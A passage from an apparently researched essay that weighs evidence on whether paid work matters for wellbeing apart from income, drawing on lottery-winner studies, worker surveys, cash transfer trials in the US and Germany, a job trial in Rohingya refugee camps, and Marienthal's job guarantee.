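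Winning money improved how people judged their lives more than how they felt. The diaries of unemployed Germans showed a similar split between life satisfaction and daily feelings. The Swedish data suggest that much of the link between income and happiness isn't causal. A $100,000 prize could pay about $6,000 a year for 20 years. Swedes with $6,000 more in yearly income are happier and in better mental health, but these differences are about three times as large as the effects of such a prize. For life satisfaction, the difference is roughly the same size as the prize's effect.

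One kind of scratchcard prize resembles a guaranteed income, paying between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years. The best prizes could replace a good salary for life. Only the winners of lump sums showed clear gains in wellbeing overall, but I wouldn't read much into this. Lindqvist and colleagues ran 20 such comparisons between groups and found two significant differences, when chance alone would produce about one. Monthly winners also got more money on average, and each extra dollar probably helps less.

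A bigger limitation is that most winners kept working. The study estimates what happens when people get more money and usually keep their jobs, and it can't show how those who resigned would have felt if they had stayed.

### How much less winners earn

Using tax and income records, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings modestly, soon after the win and for many years. With a model of how people plan their working lives, they estimated that each dollar won lowers lifetime earnings by 17 cents if won at age 20 and by 4 cents if won at age 60, when people have fewer years left to work. The average was 11 cents in a 2015 version of the paper. At that rate, someone who wins $400,000 would earn about $44,000 less over the rest of their life. That is about 15 months' pay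 for the Swedish players in the wellbeing study, who earned about $35,000 a year before they won.

Americans seem to respond more. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, linked lottery winners to administrative records and estimated that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given period lowers a household's earnings by about 50 cents. As the household then pays about 10 cents less tax on its earnings, it can spend 60 cents more:

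1.00 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60.

The 50 cents is earnings lost per dollar of the prize spent each year, while the Swedish 11 cents is lifetime earnings lost per dollar of the whole prize. Suppose a woman of 55 wins $300,000 and spends $10,000 of it a year for 30 years. Until she retires at 65, she earns $5,000 a year less than she would have, or 50 cents less for every dollar she spends from the prize. Over her lifetime she gives up $50,000 in earnings for a prize of $300,000, or about 17 cents per dollar, because she spends most of the money after she would have retired anyway.

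This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A 20-year-old with 60 years to live might work for 45 of them, so giving up 50 cents per dollar in each working year would come to about 38 cents per dollar over a lifetime. The Swedish estimate at that age is 17 cents. Taxes, benefits and the size of the prizes may account for the rest.

### Why most winners keep their jobs

Chan and colleagues report that between 85% and 89% of lottery winners surveyed in the United States and Sweden kept working. They conclude that this "underscores the non-financial value of work". This is a common reading, but most of the prizes were too small to support it.

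The average prize in the Swedish survey was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars. Spread over 30 years, that is about $13,300 a year before interest, which is too little to replace a wage. The average may also be higher than what a typical winner received. If nine people win $100,000 and one wins $3 million, the average is $390,000, but only one of them can afford to stop working for good.

The Swedish wellbeing study is similar. Its median household could expect about $1.4 million in further income over the winner's remaining life, and only eight respondents had won more than $1 million. The Swedish data therefore show what people do when they become somewhat richer, but include almost nobody whose prize made the household's other income unnecessary.

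Age matters too. A 60-year-old who needs to cover only five years before drawing a pension could spend $80,000 a year from a $400,000 prize. That may be one reason older winners were more likely to retire.

The large American prizes are better evidence that people value work for its own sake. In one US survey, winners had received an average of $7.2 million, and those who kept working had received an average of $5.2 million, or about $173,000 a year for 30 years before interest and any tax. Unless a few giant jackpots account for these averages, many of those who kept working could have lived well without a wage.

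However, the same figures imply that people who stopped working had won far more. If 85% of the winners stayed, the average prize *x* of those who left must satisfy

0.85 × 5.2 + 0.15 × *x* = 7.2,

so *x* is about $18.5 million. If 89% stayed, it is over $23 million. Even among millionaires, then, the size of the prize seems to have affected who quit. Some of those who stayed may have worried about the money running out, or about what others would think of an able adult who did nothing. Winners were also more likely to stay if work was central to their identity or if their job was psychologically rewarding, so liking the job probably mattered as well.

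The winners who "kept working" include people who worked less. Many Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. In a 2013 draft of the earnings study, which used records on about 2.5 million players, some winners reduced their hours and others left work. Someone who loses a job to a machine can't choose between these options, even if they receive the same money.

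### Offers to stop working

Researchers can use surveys to ask about sums that lotteries rarely pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Most workers said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed their current salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it.

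This offer is a better test of how much people value their jobs than a lottery win. A lottery winner who stays at work gets a wage on top of the prize and may be staying for the money, whereas a worker who turns down a guaranteed income equal to their wage gains no extra money by working. The fifth of workers who would turn down 120% of their salary are in effect willing to forgo extra income equal to a fifth of their salary to keep their job.

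By this test, most workers would rather have the same income without their current job, though 81% said they were satisfied with it. Someone can be satisfied with a job and still prefer to spend the day on something else, including another kind of work.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what motivates them most:

| Main motive | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic (purpose, learning, contributing to society) | about 33% |
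| Transactional (pay and benefits) | 26% |
| Community (belonging and socializing) | 23% |
| Status (recognition and prestige) | 17% |

So almost three-quarters of workers have a main motive other than money. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might fail to compensate people for what they would lose. That may be right for some of them, but their motives made a fairly small difference to how much they wanted in return for leaving work. Intrinsically motivated workers wanted a median guaranteed income of 80% of their salary, so many people who say they work for a sense of purpose would apparently accept less than they earn now to stop. The median for transactional workers was 70%. After adjustment for income, occupation and other differences, the average gap between the two groups was about two percentage points, or five to six if it includes people who refused every offer.

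Nearly one in four intrinsically motivated workers refused every offer, though, and some people without good jobs are attached to work too. The share who would stay at 120% was 21% among people on low incomes, 18% on middle incomes and 22% on high incomes. It was 17% among blue-collar workers and 21% among white-collar workers. A policy that suits the majority could therefore leave a sizeable minority of every income group worse off.

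In *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, Pelc asked 3,145 Americans in 2023 how likely they would be to leave their job if they won a lottery prize just large enough to maintain their current income for life. Another question described a government programme that would pay them the same amount on condition that they stopped working at that job. On a scale from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (extremely likely), the average answers were 6.58 for the lottery and 6.34 for the programme.

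If people cared only about money and free time, more of them should have said they would quit under the programme than after winning the lottery, because a lottery winner who keeps working has twice the income, while someone who turns down the programme has only the wage. Respondents leaned slightly the other way. They may dislike depending on the government or doubt that the payments would last, as Fryer's theory would suggest. In another of Pelc's experiments, people were about half a point less willing to stop working when told the monthly check would come from the government than when not told who would pay. Many respondents may also have missed that the lottery winner could have both incomes.

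### Polls about a world without jobs

People sound much more attached to work when pollsters ask about society as a whole. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes the December 2025 poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Fewer than 30% thought it would be good that people could then pursue their own interests. Young respondents liked the idea more than most, but their share was also below 30%. Respondents also preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income.

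Blue Rose found the same preference in March 2026. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 54% of respondents wanted the government to prioritize creating jobs for people displaced by AI, while 17% preferred direct income support. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology think tank, dismisses that report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, noting that it ends by testing which messages win the party support. The wording concerns me more than the motive, because the first option promised "good-paying jobs" and the second only offered people money to meet "their basic needs". Someone who didn't care about work could choose the first option because it pays more.

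A survey without this problem also found that people consider work important. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), which Elon University published in October, 70% of US workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% said the same about their identity. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. That question is about less meaningful jobs, so it doesn't measure what people expect from having no job. Only 26% thought AI would make it easier for workers to flourish within five years, while 34% thought it would make it harder.

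Most people think that jobs are essential to dignity but are also willing to leave their own, perhaps because they believe that they would cope without work and other people wouldn't. They may also be imagining different situations. Someone who accepts an offer to stop working has chosen to leave and can probably find another job if they get bored, but in a world without jobs they would have neither option.

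The survey questions also concern people's current jobs. A nurse who would quit a hospital job tomorrow if the pay continued might take a part-time post at a hospice a month later. In Jacobs's survey, people attached to their work for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had a guaranteed income and could no longer do their job.

Hypothetical answers can show how people compare a job with money now, which groups would be most reluctant to leave, and which policies voters might support. They are much weaker evidence about how people would feel after a year without work. Respondents don't have to act on their answers, and they may forget to count the latent functions of their job when they say how much money they would need to leave it. Someone who has only been without work while unemployed could make the opposite mistake, expecting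 misery because they remember the stigma and the unpaid bills.

Real lottery winners can't settle whether workers would do what they say, because the winners' prizes and choices differed from those the workers were asked to imagine. Trials of regular cash payments come closer in one respect, because people can decide how much to work while they are receiving the money.

### Whether AI will take the enjoyable tasks

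All these surveys ask about jobs as they are now, and people's answers may change if AI changes what they do at work. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found some signs that AI may take over the interesting parts and leave people with the drudgery, the opposite of what optimists expect.

They asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, on questions such as whether a task made them feel satisfied or left them free to decide how to do it. They then had the language model GPT-4o play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They measured exposure to AI with an index based on patents, and counted a task as exposed if it was in the top quarter. Exposure means that AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up a lot, and doesn't imply that it will replace anyone.

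Among tasks done mainly on a computer, the exposed ones scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Tasks that involved emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships were less exposed. For example, an art director's first sketch of a layout is exposed, while counselling a student about personal problems is much less so.

The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers treated a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and most of the ratings came from a model. Its ratings differed from human workers' ratings by 1.1 points on average, although the workers disagreed with one another almost as much. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences remained. The exception was creativity, so the claim that AI threatens creative tasks in particular depends on the model's ratings.

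If the pattern is real, people could keep their jobs but lose some of the pleasure and freedom in their work, much as workers in Gans's model lose some of its meaning. More of them might then accept an offer to leave, but only because the job had got worse. AI could also improve a job. A designer, for example, might enjoy the work more if AI produced the first ten sketches and left the choice to them. Ratings of how pleasant a task is don't show whether workers want to hand it over, so *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) asks them directly.

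## Cash transfer trials

Researchers have tested regular cash payments since the 1960s. Between 1968 and 1982, experiments in the United States and Canada tested a negative income tax, in which the state tops up low incomes and pays less as people earn more. Recipients have less reason to work because they have more money and keep less of each extra dollar they earn. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that early analyses suggested the payments broke up marriages.

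Newer trials mostly use unconditional cash transfers. Recipients get the same amount whatever they earn, so if they work less, the reason is the money itself and not a penalty on earning.

### Texas and Illinois

Vivalt and colleagues report on a trial by the research organization OpenResearch. The trial randomly assigned 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old. On average, their households had three people and an income of about $29,900 a year, which the larger payment raised by about 40%.

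Recipients worked slightly less than the comparison group. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Not counting the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower, and household income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar the household received.

Employment rose in both groups, but a little less among recipients. When they joined, 58% of participants had a job. In later surveys, 74% of the comparison group and about 72% of recipients had one. Adding employers' records widens the gap to 4.1 points. Recipients' spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. The employment gap grew for much of the trial and seems to have narrowed towards the end, when recipients were looking for work more actively.

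The money made people feel better at first. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that it lowered stress by almost a tenth of a standard deviation in the first year. The difference was gone by the second year, and in the third, recipients reported slightly more stress than the comparison group, though this could be due to chance. Life satisfaction and the balance of good and bad feelings also improved early and then fell back. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found the same short-lived relief from stress among parents.

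Miller and colleagues can rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than about *d* = 0.03 over the whole trial. Their average hides much of the early relief because it gives more weight to the later years, but that weighting is right for measuring lasting effects.

The relief may have faded because recipients got used to the money. They may also have taken on commitments they would struggle to keep once the payments ended. They paid more rent and made larger monthly debt payments, while their net worth barely changed. Someone who moved to a better apartment in 2021 would have had good reason to worry about the rent by the summer of 2023. But the relief had faded by the second year, when at least twelve months of payments remained, so worry about the payments ending can't explain all of it. The pandemic may have mattered too, since extra cash is probably most reassuring when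 jobs are disappearing.

### Germany

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen ("basic income pilot project") found much larger gains in wellbeing, and those gains lasted. More than two million people applied. The researchers chose applicants aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on €1,100 to €2,600 a month after tax, and sorted them into groups of 32 similar people. They drew two people from each group to receive €1,200 a month for three years, starting in 2021. The rest got only small payments for completing surveys.

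| | Texas and Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 | 1,580 |
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| People per household at the start | 3.0 | 1 |
| Rise in household income | about 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Had paid work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Effect on employment | −4.1 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Effect on weekly hours | −1.3 | −1.3 (not significant) |
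| Effect on mental health (*d*) | at most 0.03 | 0.31 |

Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found that life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations and sense of purpose by 0.25. A combined index of mental health and wellbeing was 0.38 higher among recipients than in the comparison group during the payments, and 0.36 higher 18 months after they ended. The gain in satisfaction with income was 0.68 after six months, but had faded to 0.13 and was no longer significant 18 months after the last payment. The lasting benefits therefore don't seem to come just from having more to spend.

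Recipients saved more than a third of the money and gave 7% to 8% of it to charities, family and friends. They also felt more autonomous (0.32). This fits Fryer's view that secure money helps because it lets people choose and plan. Their savings would have kept giving them some security after the payments stopped.

The gain in purpose is less certain than the others. Recipients happened to start with a slightly weaker sense of purpose than the comparison group, and the gain is only weakly significant without an adjustment for this difference.

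*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann et al., 2025) found almost no change in employment. According to WU Vienna, both the public and academic experts had expected a considerably larger effect. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less on average, and some seem to have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, but with so few recipients this could be chance.

The German and US cash transfers may have had the same effect on work. In UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview on a site that campaigns for basic income, Miriam Witz of the German project says that the US trial found slightly shorter hours and the German one found no reduction, but this doesn't show that the effects differed. The two estimates are nearly identical, and the American one is statistically significant because the trial was much bigger. The German margin of error for employment is about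 5 points either way, a range that includes the American result.

### Other trials

In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month, roughly what they would have had from basic unemployment benefit. They no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. The experiment therefore changed the conditions of their income more than its size. Verho and colleagues (2022, cited by Bernhard and colleagues) found no effect on employment. In a survey near the end, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than people on ordinary benefits. That would fit the relief unemployed Germans felt when they retired and could stop searching for work, but most people in both Finnish groups didn't answer the survey.

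*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that were randomized trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence that cash leaves work unaffected, because only four of the 30 trials had 500 or more recipients. If a trial has 100 people in each group and half of them work, the margin of error for its effect on employment is about 14 percentage points. Averaging many small trials helps, but only if unwelcome results are as likely to be published as welcome ones.

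Some smaller trials also report better mental health. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) compared 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years with 200 who did not. Recipients reported less mental distress, but Bohmann and colleagues list the trial among those without evidence of a durable improvement. A trial among Black women in Georgia, *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), is a better counterexample to the fading in Texas and Illinois, because recipients had less distress and better sleep than the comparison group after both one and two years.

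Cash also modestly improves wellbeing in poorer countries. Bohmann and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which McGuire and colleagues estimated average gains of 0.13 standard deviations in life satisfaction and 0.07 in mental health.

### Why the results differ

The German recipients gained the most, even though they were the best off of all these groups. Extra money should help most where people have least, so starting poverty can't explain this pattern. If it had an effect, something else must have outweighed it.

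The size of the payment may explain the difference in results. In Texas and Illinois, $1,000 supported an average of three people, or about $333 each, while every German recipient had €1,200 to themselves. Bohmann and colleagues think having sole control of the money mattered as much as the amount, because the German recipients didn't have to negotiate with a partner or put children first. Researchers could test this by looking separately at the American recipients who lived alone.

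The German participants also had less need to spend the money on emergencies. Nearly all had a job, and Germany has largely universal health insurance. By contrast, about 29% of the American participants had no health insurance when they joined. A German who received an extra €1,200 could save €450 and visit friends in another city, while an American might have spent the same sum on a dentist, a car repair and overdue rent. Those are good uses of money, but they leave less for changing one's life or saving for when the payments end.

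The results also depend on when researchers measure wellbeing. If the OpenResearch trial had ended after a year, it would have looked like a success for mental health. In a short pilot, early relief can easily look like a lasting benefit. Temporary relief doesn't explain the German gains, which stayed roughly constant for three years.

People in the comparison group may also feel worse because they missed out. In Germany, the 1,580 people in this group came close to winning €43,200 and then answered questions about their lives every six months. In the American trial, people had signed up for "$50 or more" a month, so those who stayed on $50 at least got what they were promised.

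Disappointment in the comparison group could explain some of the German gains better than others. Relative to the start of the trial, life satisfaction rose by 0.28 standard deviations among recipients and fell by 0.08 in the comparison group, so about a fifth of the difference came from the fall. Sense of purpose rose by 0.12 among recipients and fell by 0.13 in the comparison group, so the fall made up more than half of the difference. The comparison group's mental health didn't get worse. Bohmann and colleagues also checked a national survey and found no general improvement in Germans' mental health that could have masked a decline caused by disappointment.

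Recipients might also have exaggerated their wellbeing out of gratitude, or to help the case for basic income, which the charity that paid them, Mein Grundeinkommen, supports. But at the end they were no keener on the policy than the comparison group, and what they reported about their work matched official records. A physical measure of stress would have been more convincing, but too few participants sent in the hair samples that the researchers planned to test for the stress hormone cortisol. In the American trial, blood tests showed no improvement in a marker of inflammation linked to chronic stress, which agrees with what participants there said about their mental health.

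The difference in money per person seems the most plausible explanation for the gap between the two trials' results, with savings and the German safety net contributing. But the trials differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters.

### Extra money for people with jobs

None of these trials shows what happens when a payment replaces a wage. Most recipients kept working or looking for work, and the cash came on top of whatever they earned. It was also too little for most of them to live on. The German payment was close to the poverty line for a single person, and the American one was 40% of the average participating household's existing income.

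The payments were also temporary, which gave people a reason to keep their jobs. Longer trials pay less. Baby's First Years, which gives low-income American mothers $333 a month for six years, has found no effect on their employment, according to Vivalt and colleagues. In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in some villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Early results showed no overall fall in work, though people moved from wage jobs into self-employment. These villagers can plan much further ahead than the Americans or Germans could, but they still need to farm, trade or earn wages.

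Recipients still lived among people with jobs, who expected them to have one. The payments don't seem to have weakened this expectation. A companion paper on political attitudes, summarized on Sarah Miller's page *New Research*, found some evidence that American recipients came to see work as more important. Recipients were also about 4 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report a disability. They may have had conditions diagnosed because they could afford to see a doctor. But Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that people without jobs may have begun to think of themselves as disabled because this carries less stigma than unemployment. They would then resemble the unemployed European men who started calling themselves retired.

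The economist Ioana Marinescu applies the American evidence to AI in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*. She argues that governments can replace lost wages but may find it harder to replace the happiness and meaning people get from jobs, because more income doesn't necessarily improve wellbeing in the long run. Her conclusion may be right, but the American trial is weak evidence for it because it compared people who had extra money with people who didn't. Measuring the value of jobs would require comparing people with and without jobs who had the same income. The German trial is also evidence that money can add to people's sense of purpose, although its recipients had jobs too.

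### What people did with the freed time

A drop of 1.3 hours a week sounds as if everyone left early on Fridays. In the American trial, though, the reduction came mainly from people who had no job at all, and low-paid jobs often don't let workers choose their hours. If 4 recipients in every 100 went without a job of 32 hours a week and the other 96 changed nothing, the average would fall by

0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 hours.

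Participants recorded how they spent whole days in a phone app, in 15-minute steps. Leisure increased most, followed by travel other than commuting. Time spent on childcare, exercise, job search and self-improvement did not increase, and the trial was large enough to rule out even small changes. Recipients didn't sleep more either. Some younger recipients may have studied more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

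They also didn't spend noticeably more time with friends or family. The only notable change in who they spent time with was less time with their boss, and that could be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. On average, then, people who worked less didn't use the time to replace the social contact or collective purpose of a job. They mostly seem to have rested and enjoyed themselves, which is a good reason to want time off.

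German recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends than the comparison group, an increase of 15%. They may also have slept one to two and a half hours more a week, depending on the method. Volunteering rose from 57 to 80 minutes a week, though this could be chance. Most recipients hadn't reduced their working hours, so the extra time with friends probably had as much to do with being able to pay for social activities as with having more free time. Recipients also spent €37 a month more on leisure and €188 more on travel.

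Vivalt and colleagues argue that people who give up earnings for free time show that they value it highly. This choice is reasonable evidence of what recipients wanted, but weaker evidence that the free time did them good, because the latent functions of a job are easy to overlook.

In the American trial, the effect on work grew while the gains in wellbeing faded, which could suggest that being without a job did harm. Bohmann and colleagues suggest something similar when they cite Jahoda's latent functions to help explain why Americans benefited less than Germans. But too few people stopped working for this to explain much. Suppose that being without a job lowered mental health by half a standard deviation, as much as the gap between unemployed and employed people in Paul and Moser's meta-analysis. With 4 in 100 people affected, the average would fall by

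0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

The first-year relief from stress was almost five times as large, and the gap between the two trials about fourteen times.

The same arithmetic means that the trial would probably have missed even a serious harm or a large benefit to the people who stopped working. Looking at them separately wouldn't help, because illness, small children or dislike of a job can lead people to stop working and also affect their wellbeing. Studies of retirement attribute changes in wellbeing at the pension age to the people it led to stop working. Researchers can't do the same with the payment, because the money also affects people who keep their jobs. To separate the effect of work from that of income, a trial would have to change whether people work while keeping their income the same.

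## Trials that provide work or shorten it

Researchers can find out what a job is worth apart from its pay by giving some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this kind in the camps in Bangladesh where more than 750,000 Rohingya people took refuge after Myanmar's army drove them out in 2017.

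### A job or the same money

Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment. Only 11% of the 745 participants had worked in the previous month. The participants spent an average of eight hours a day on activities such as napping or sitting idle, and 38% had moderate or severe symptoms on a depression questionnaire.

The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhood blocks to three groups and followed the participants for eight weeks. Everyone answered a five-minute survey each week. About three days a week, the workers also walked around their block four times and marked on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing, such as eating or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers explained that aid organizations wanted the information to plan their services.

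| | Control | Cash | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (approximate) | 165 | 165 | 415 |
| Weekly payment | 50 taka ($0.60) | 450 taka ($5.30) | 450 taka on average |
| Weekly hours of work | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Effect on wellbeing index | – | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.21 |

The index combines seven standardized measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year of weekly counselling among mothers in the same camps. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, so their reported gains probably weren't just an attempt to please the interviewers.

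Cash alone had little effect on the index, although it at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week. Life satisfaction, however, rose significantly both with cash alone and with the job. Swedish lottery winners similarly showed clearer gains in life satisfaction than in happiness or mental health.

On these figures, money accounts for just under 30% (0.06 / 0.21) of the benefit of a paid job. The surveys of Jahoda's latent functions imply a similar share, but the estimated effect of cash is too imprecise for the match to mean much.

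After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. Of all the workers, 97% wanted the extra week, and 73% of those would do it for nothing. The researchers then offered these volunteers 200 taka to answer a short survey instead, about as much as the average participant had in savings. Of the volunteers, 78% still preferred to work unpaid, so the share of all workers who gave up money to work was

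0.97 × 0.73 × 0.78 ≈ 55%.

Hussam and colleagues' abstract gives 66%, which doesn't match this breakdown. Either way, most of the workers valued the job for more than its pay. They may have hoped it would lead to other jobs, but six weeks later they were no more likely than the cash group to have work or expect it.

### Why the job helped

The evidence for most of Jahoda's functions is weak here. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, from an average of 14, and the extra conversations took place on days off. Giving randomly chosen workers a calendar of all their working days in advance made no difference to their wellbeing. This is a poor test of time structure, though, because workers without the calendar also had some schedule.

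The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Participants ranked themselves on a scale where 10 was the most valued member of their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they got only the cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. This pattern looks more like an effect of the norm that men should provide for their families than of a general need for routine. Hardly anyone in the camp had a job, so the norm seems to have persisted even though almost nobody could meet it.

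Even among people who had a job, each extra day since they had last worked lowered their wellbeing by about 0.1 standard deviations. They were also paid less in weeks when they worked fewer days, but this probably explains little of the drop, because cash had only a weak effect on wellbeing.

A trial in a camp can show that a job is worth more than its pay to people who have very little else to do, but not how much a job would add for someone with a secure income who is free to travel, study or start a club. Hussam and colleagues found that people who had been more idle before the trial didn't benefit more, which suggests that relief from boredom isn't the whole explanation. But nearly everyone in the camp was idle for much of the day, so there may have been too little variation to detect a difference.

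The job was also rare. Only five of the roughly 200 adults in each block took part, and being one of the few with a job may feel better than having a job that everybody gets. The job was part-time, lasted two months, and came with a kind employer. Hussam and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn against applying its results to other kinds of work.

### Marienthal's job guarantee

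Marienthal, where Jahoda's team studied mass unemployment in the 1930s, is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, Austria's public employment service guaranteed a job there to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme so that they could evaluate it, and they report their evaluation in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

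Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they did work such as renovating furniture, looking after public gardens and helping elderly residents. Jobs paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation, and the organizers fitted them to people's health, interests and available hours. Nobody refused a job, although people could have done so without losing their benefits.

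Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants into 31 pairs on characteristics such as age, education, health and time spent unemployed. A random draw decided which member of each pair would start in October and which in February. When the researchers surveyed them in February 2021, the first group had jobs and the second was just beginning its training. The questionnaire included a scale based on Jahoda's theory. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

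| Outcome | In the programme | Still waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Subjective wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

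Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Kasy and Lehner mention time structure among the benefits in their introduction, but the effect on it is small and could easily be chance. Even the results for wellbeing and recognition are borderline. They come from one-sided tests, which can detect only improvements, and both would narrowly fail the usual two-sided test. With about 43 people answering, only large effects would have been clear.

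The bigger problem is that participants' average income rose from €888 to €1,280 a month, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from having work rather than the extra money. To separate the two, it would have needed a group that received the extra €392 a month without a job, like the cash group in Bangladesh.

Everyone in the trial eventually got the offer, so Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. In early 2022, participants still had higher income, wellbeing and social status than people in those towns, but not significantly less depression or anxiety. In February 2021, participants still waiting to start work already had higher status than people in the other towns. The prospect of a job may have been enough to make them feel better. However, only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns answered, and they may not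 be typical.

To estimate the effect on the whole town, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar municipalities, chosen to match its unemployment over the previous ten years. The programme cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of the working-age population. Short-term unemployment didn't rise, so the guaranteed jobs don't seem to have displaced ordinary ones. Public spending per participant was 28% higher than in the comparison towns, because the programme cost more than it saved in benefits.

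### Work relief in the 1930s

The trials in Bangladesh and Austria followed people for weeks or a few years, but evidence from the Civilian Conservation Corps covers a much longer period. Between 1933 and 1942, this US programme gave three million poor, unemployed young men manual work in forests and parks. They lived in camps and earned $30 a month, of which $25 was sent directly to their families.

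*The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) traced about 25,000 participants from Colorado and New Mexico through census, social security and death records. It compared men who served longer in the program with men who served less time. A year of service had no clear effect on employment or wages soon afterwards, but it was linked to about one more year of life and 5.2% higher lifetime earnings.

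Men who stayed longer in the Conservation Corps may have been different from the start. To check whether this biased their results, Aizer and colleagues used a randomized trial from the 1990s of Job Corps, a training programme modelled on the Conservation Corps. Because chance decided who could join, they could measure how far a simple comparison of long and short stays missed the true short-term effect. They assumed the same bias affected the Conservation Corps data and corrected for it, which barely changed their estimates.

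This is decent evidence that the programme helped, but it only weakly supports crediting the work, because the camps also provided food, housing and medical care to men who were often undernourished. An extra year of service added about an inch to their height, which a sense of purpose is unlikely to explain. Job Corps can't isolate the effect of work either, because it mainly provides education and training, along with housing and meals.

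### How many hours are enough

The refugees benefited from only seven and a half hours of work a week. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found something similar in Britain. It used an annual survey of about 85,000 people of working age from 2009 to 2018 to track how each person's mental health changed when their working hours did. The table shows the estimated improvement in mental health, compared with having no job, on a 36-point scale.

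| Previous situation | Up to 8 hours a week | 36–40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| Unemployed women | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Men out of the labor force | 0.38 (not significant) | 0.64 (not significant) |
| Women out of the labor force | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that about one day of paid work a week is enough to get the mental health benefits of a job. They suggest that if paid work becomes scarce, societies should share it through much shorter working weeks instead of leaving some people with none. The estimates hold household income constant, which makes them more relevant to a future in which people's income doesn't depend on their hours.

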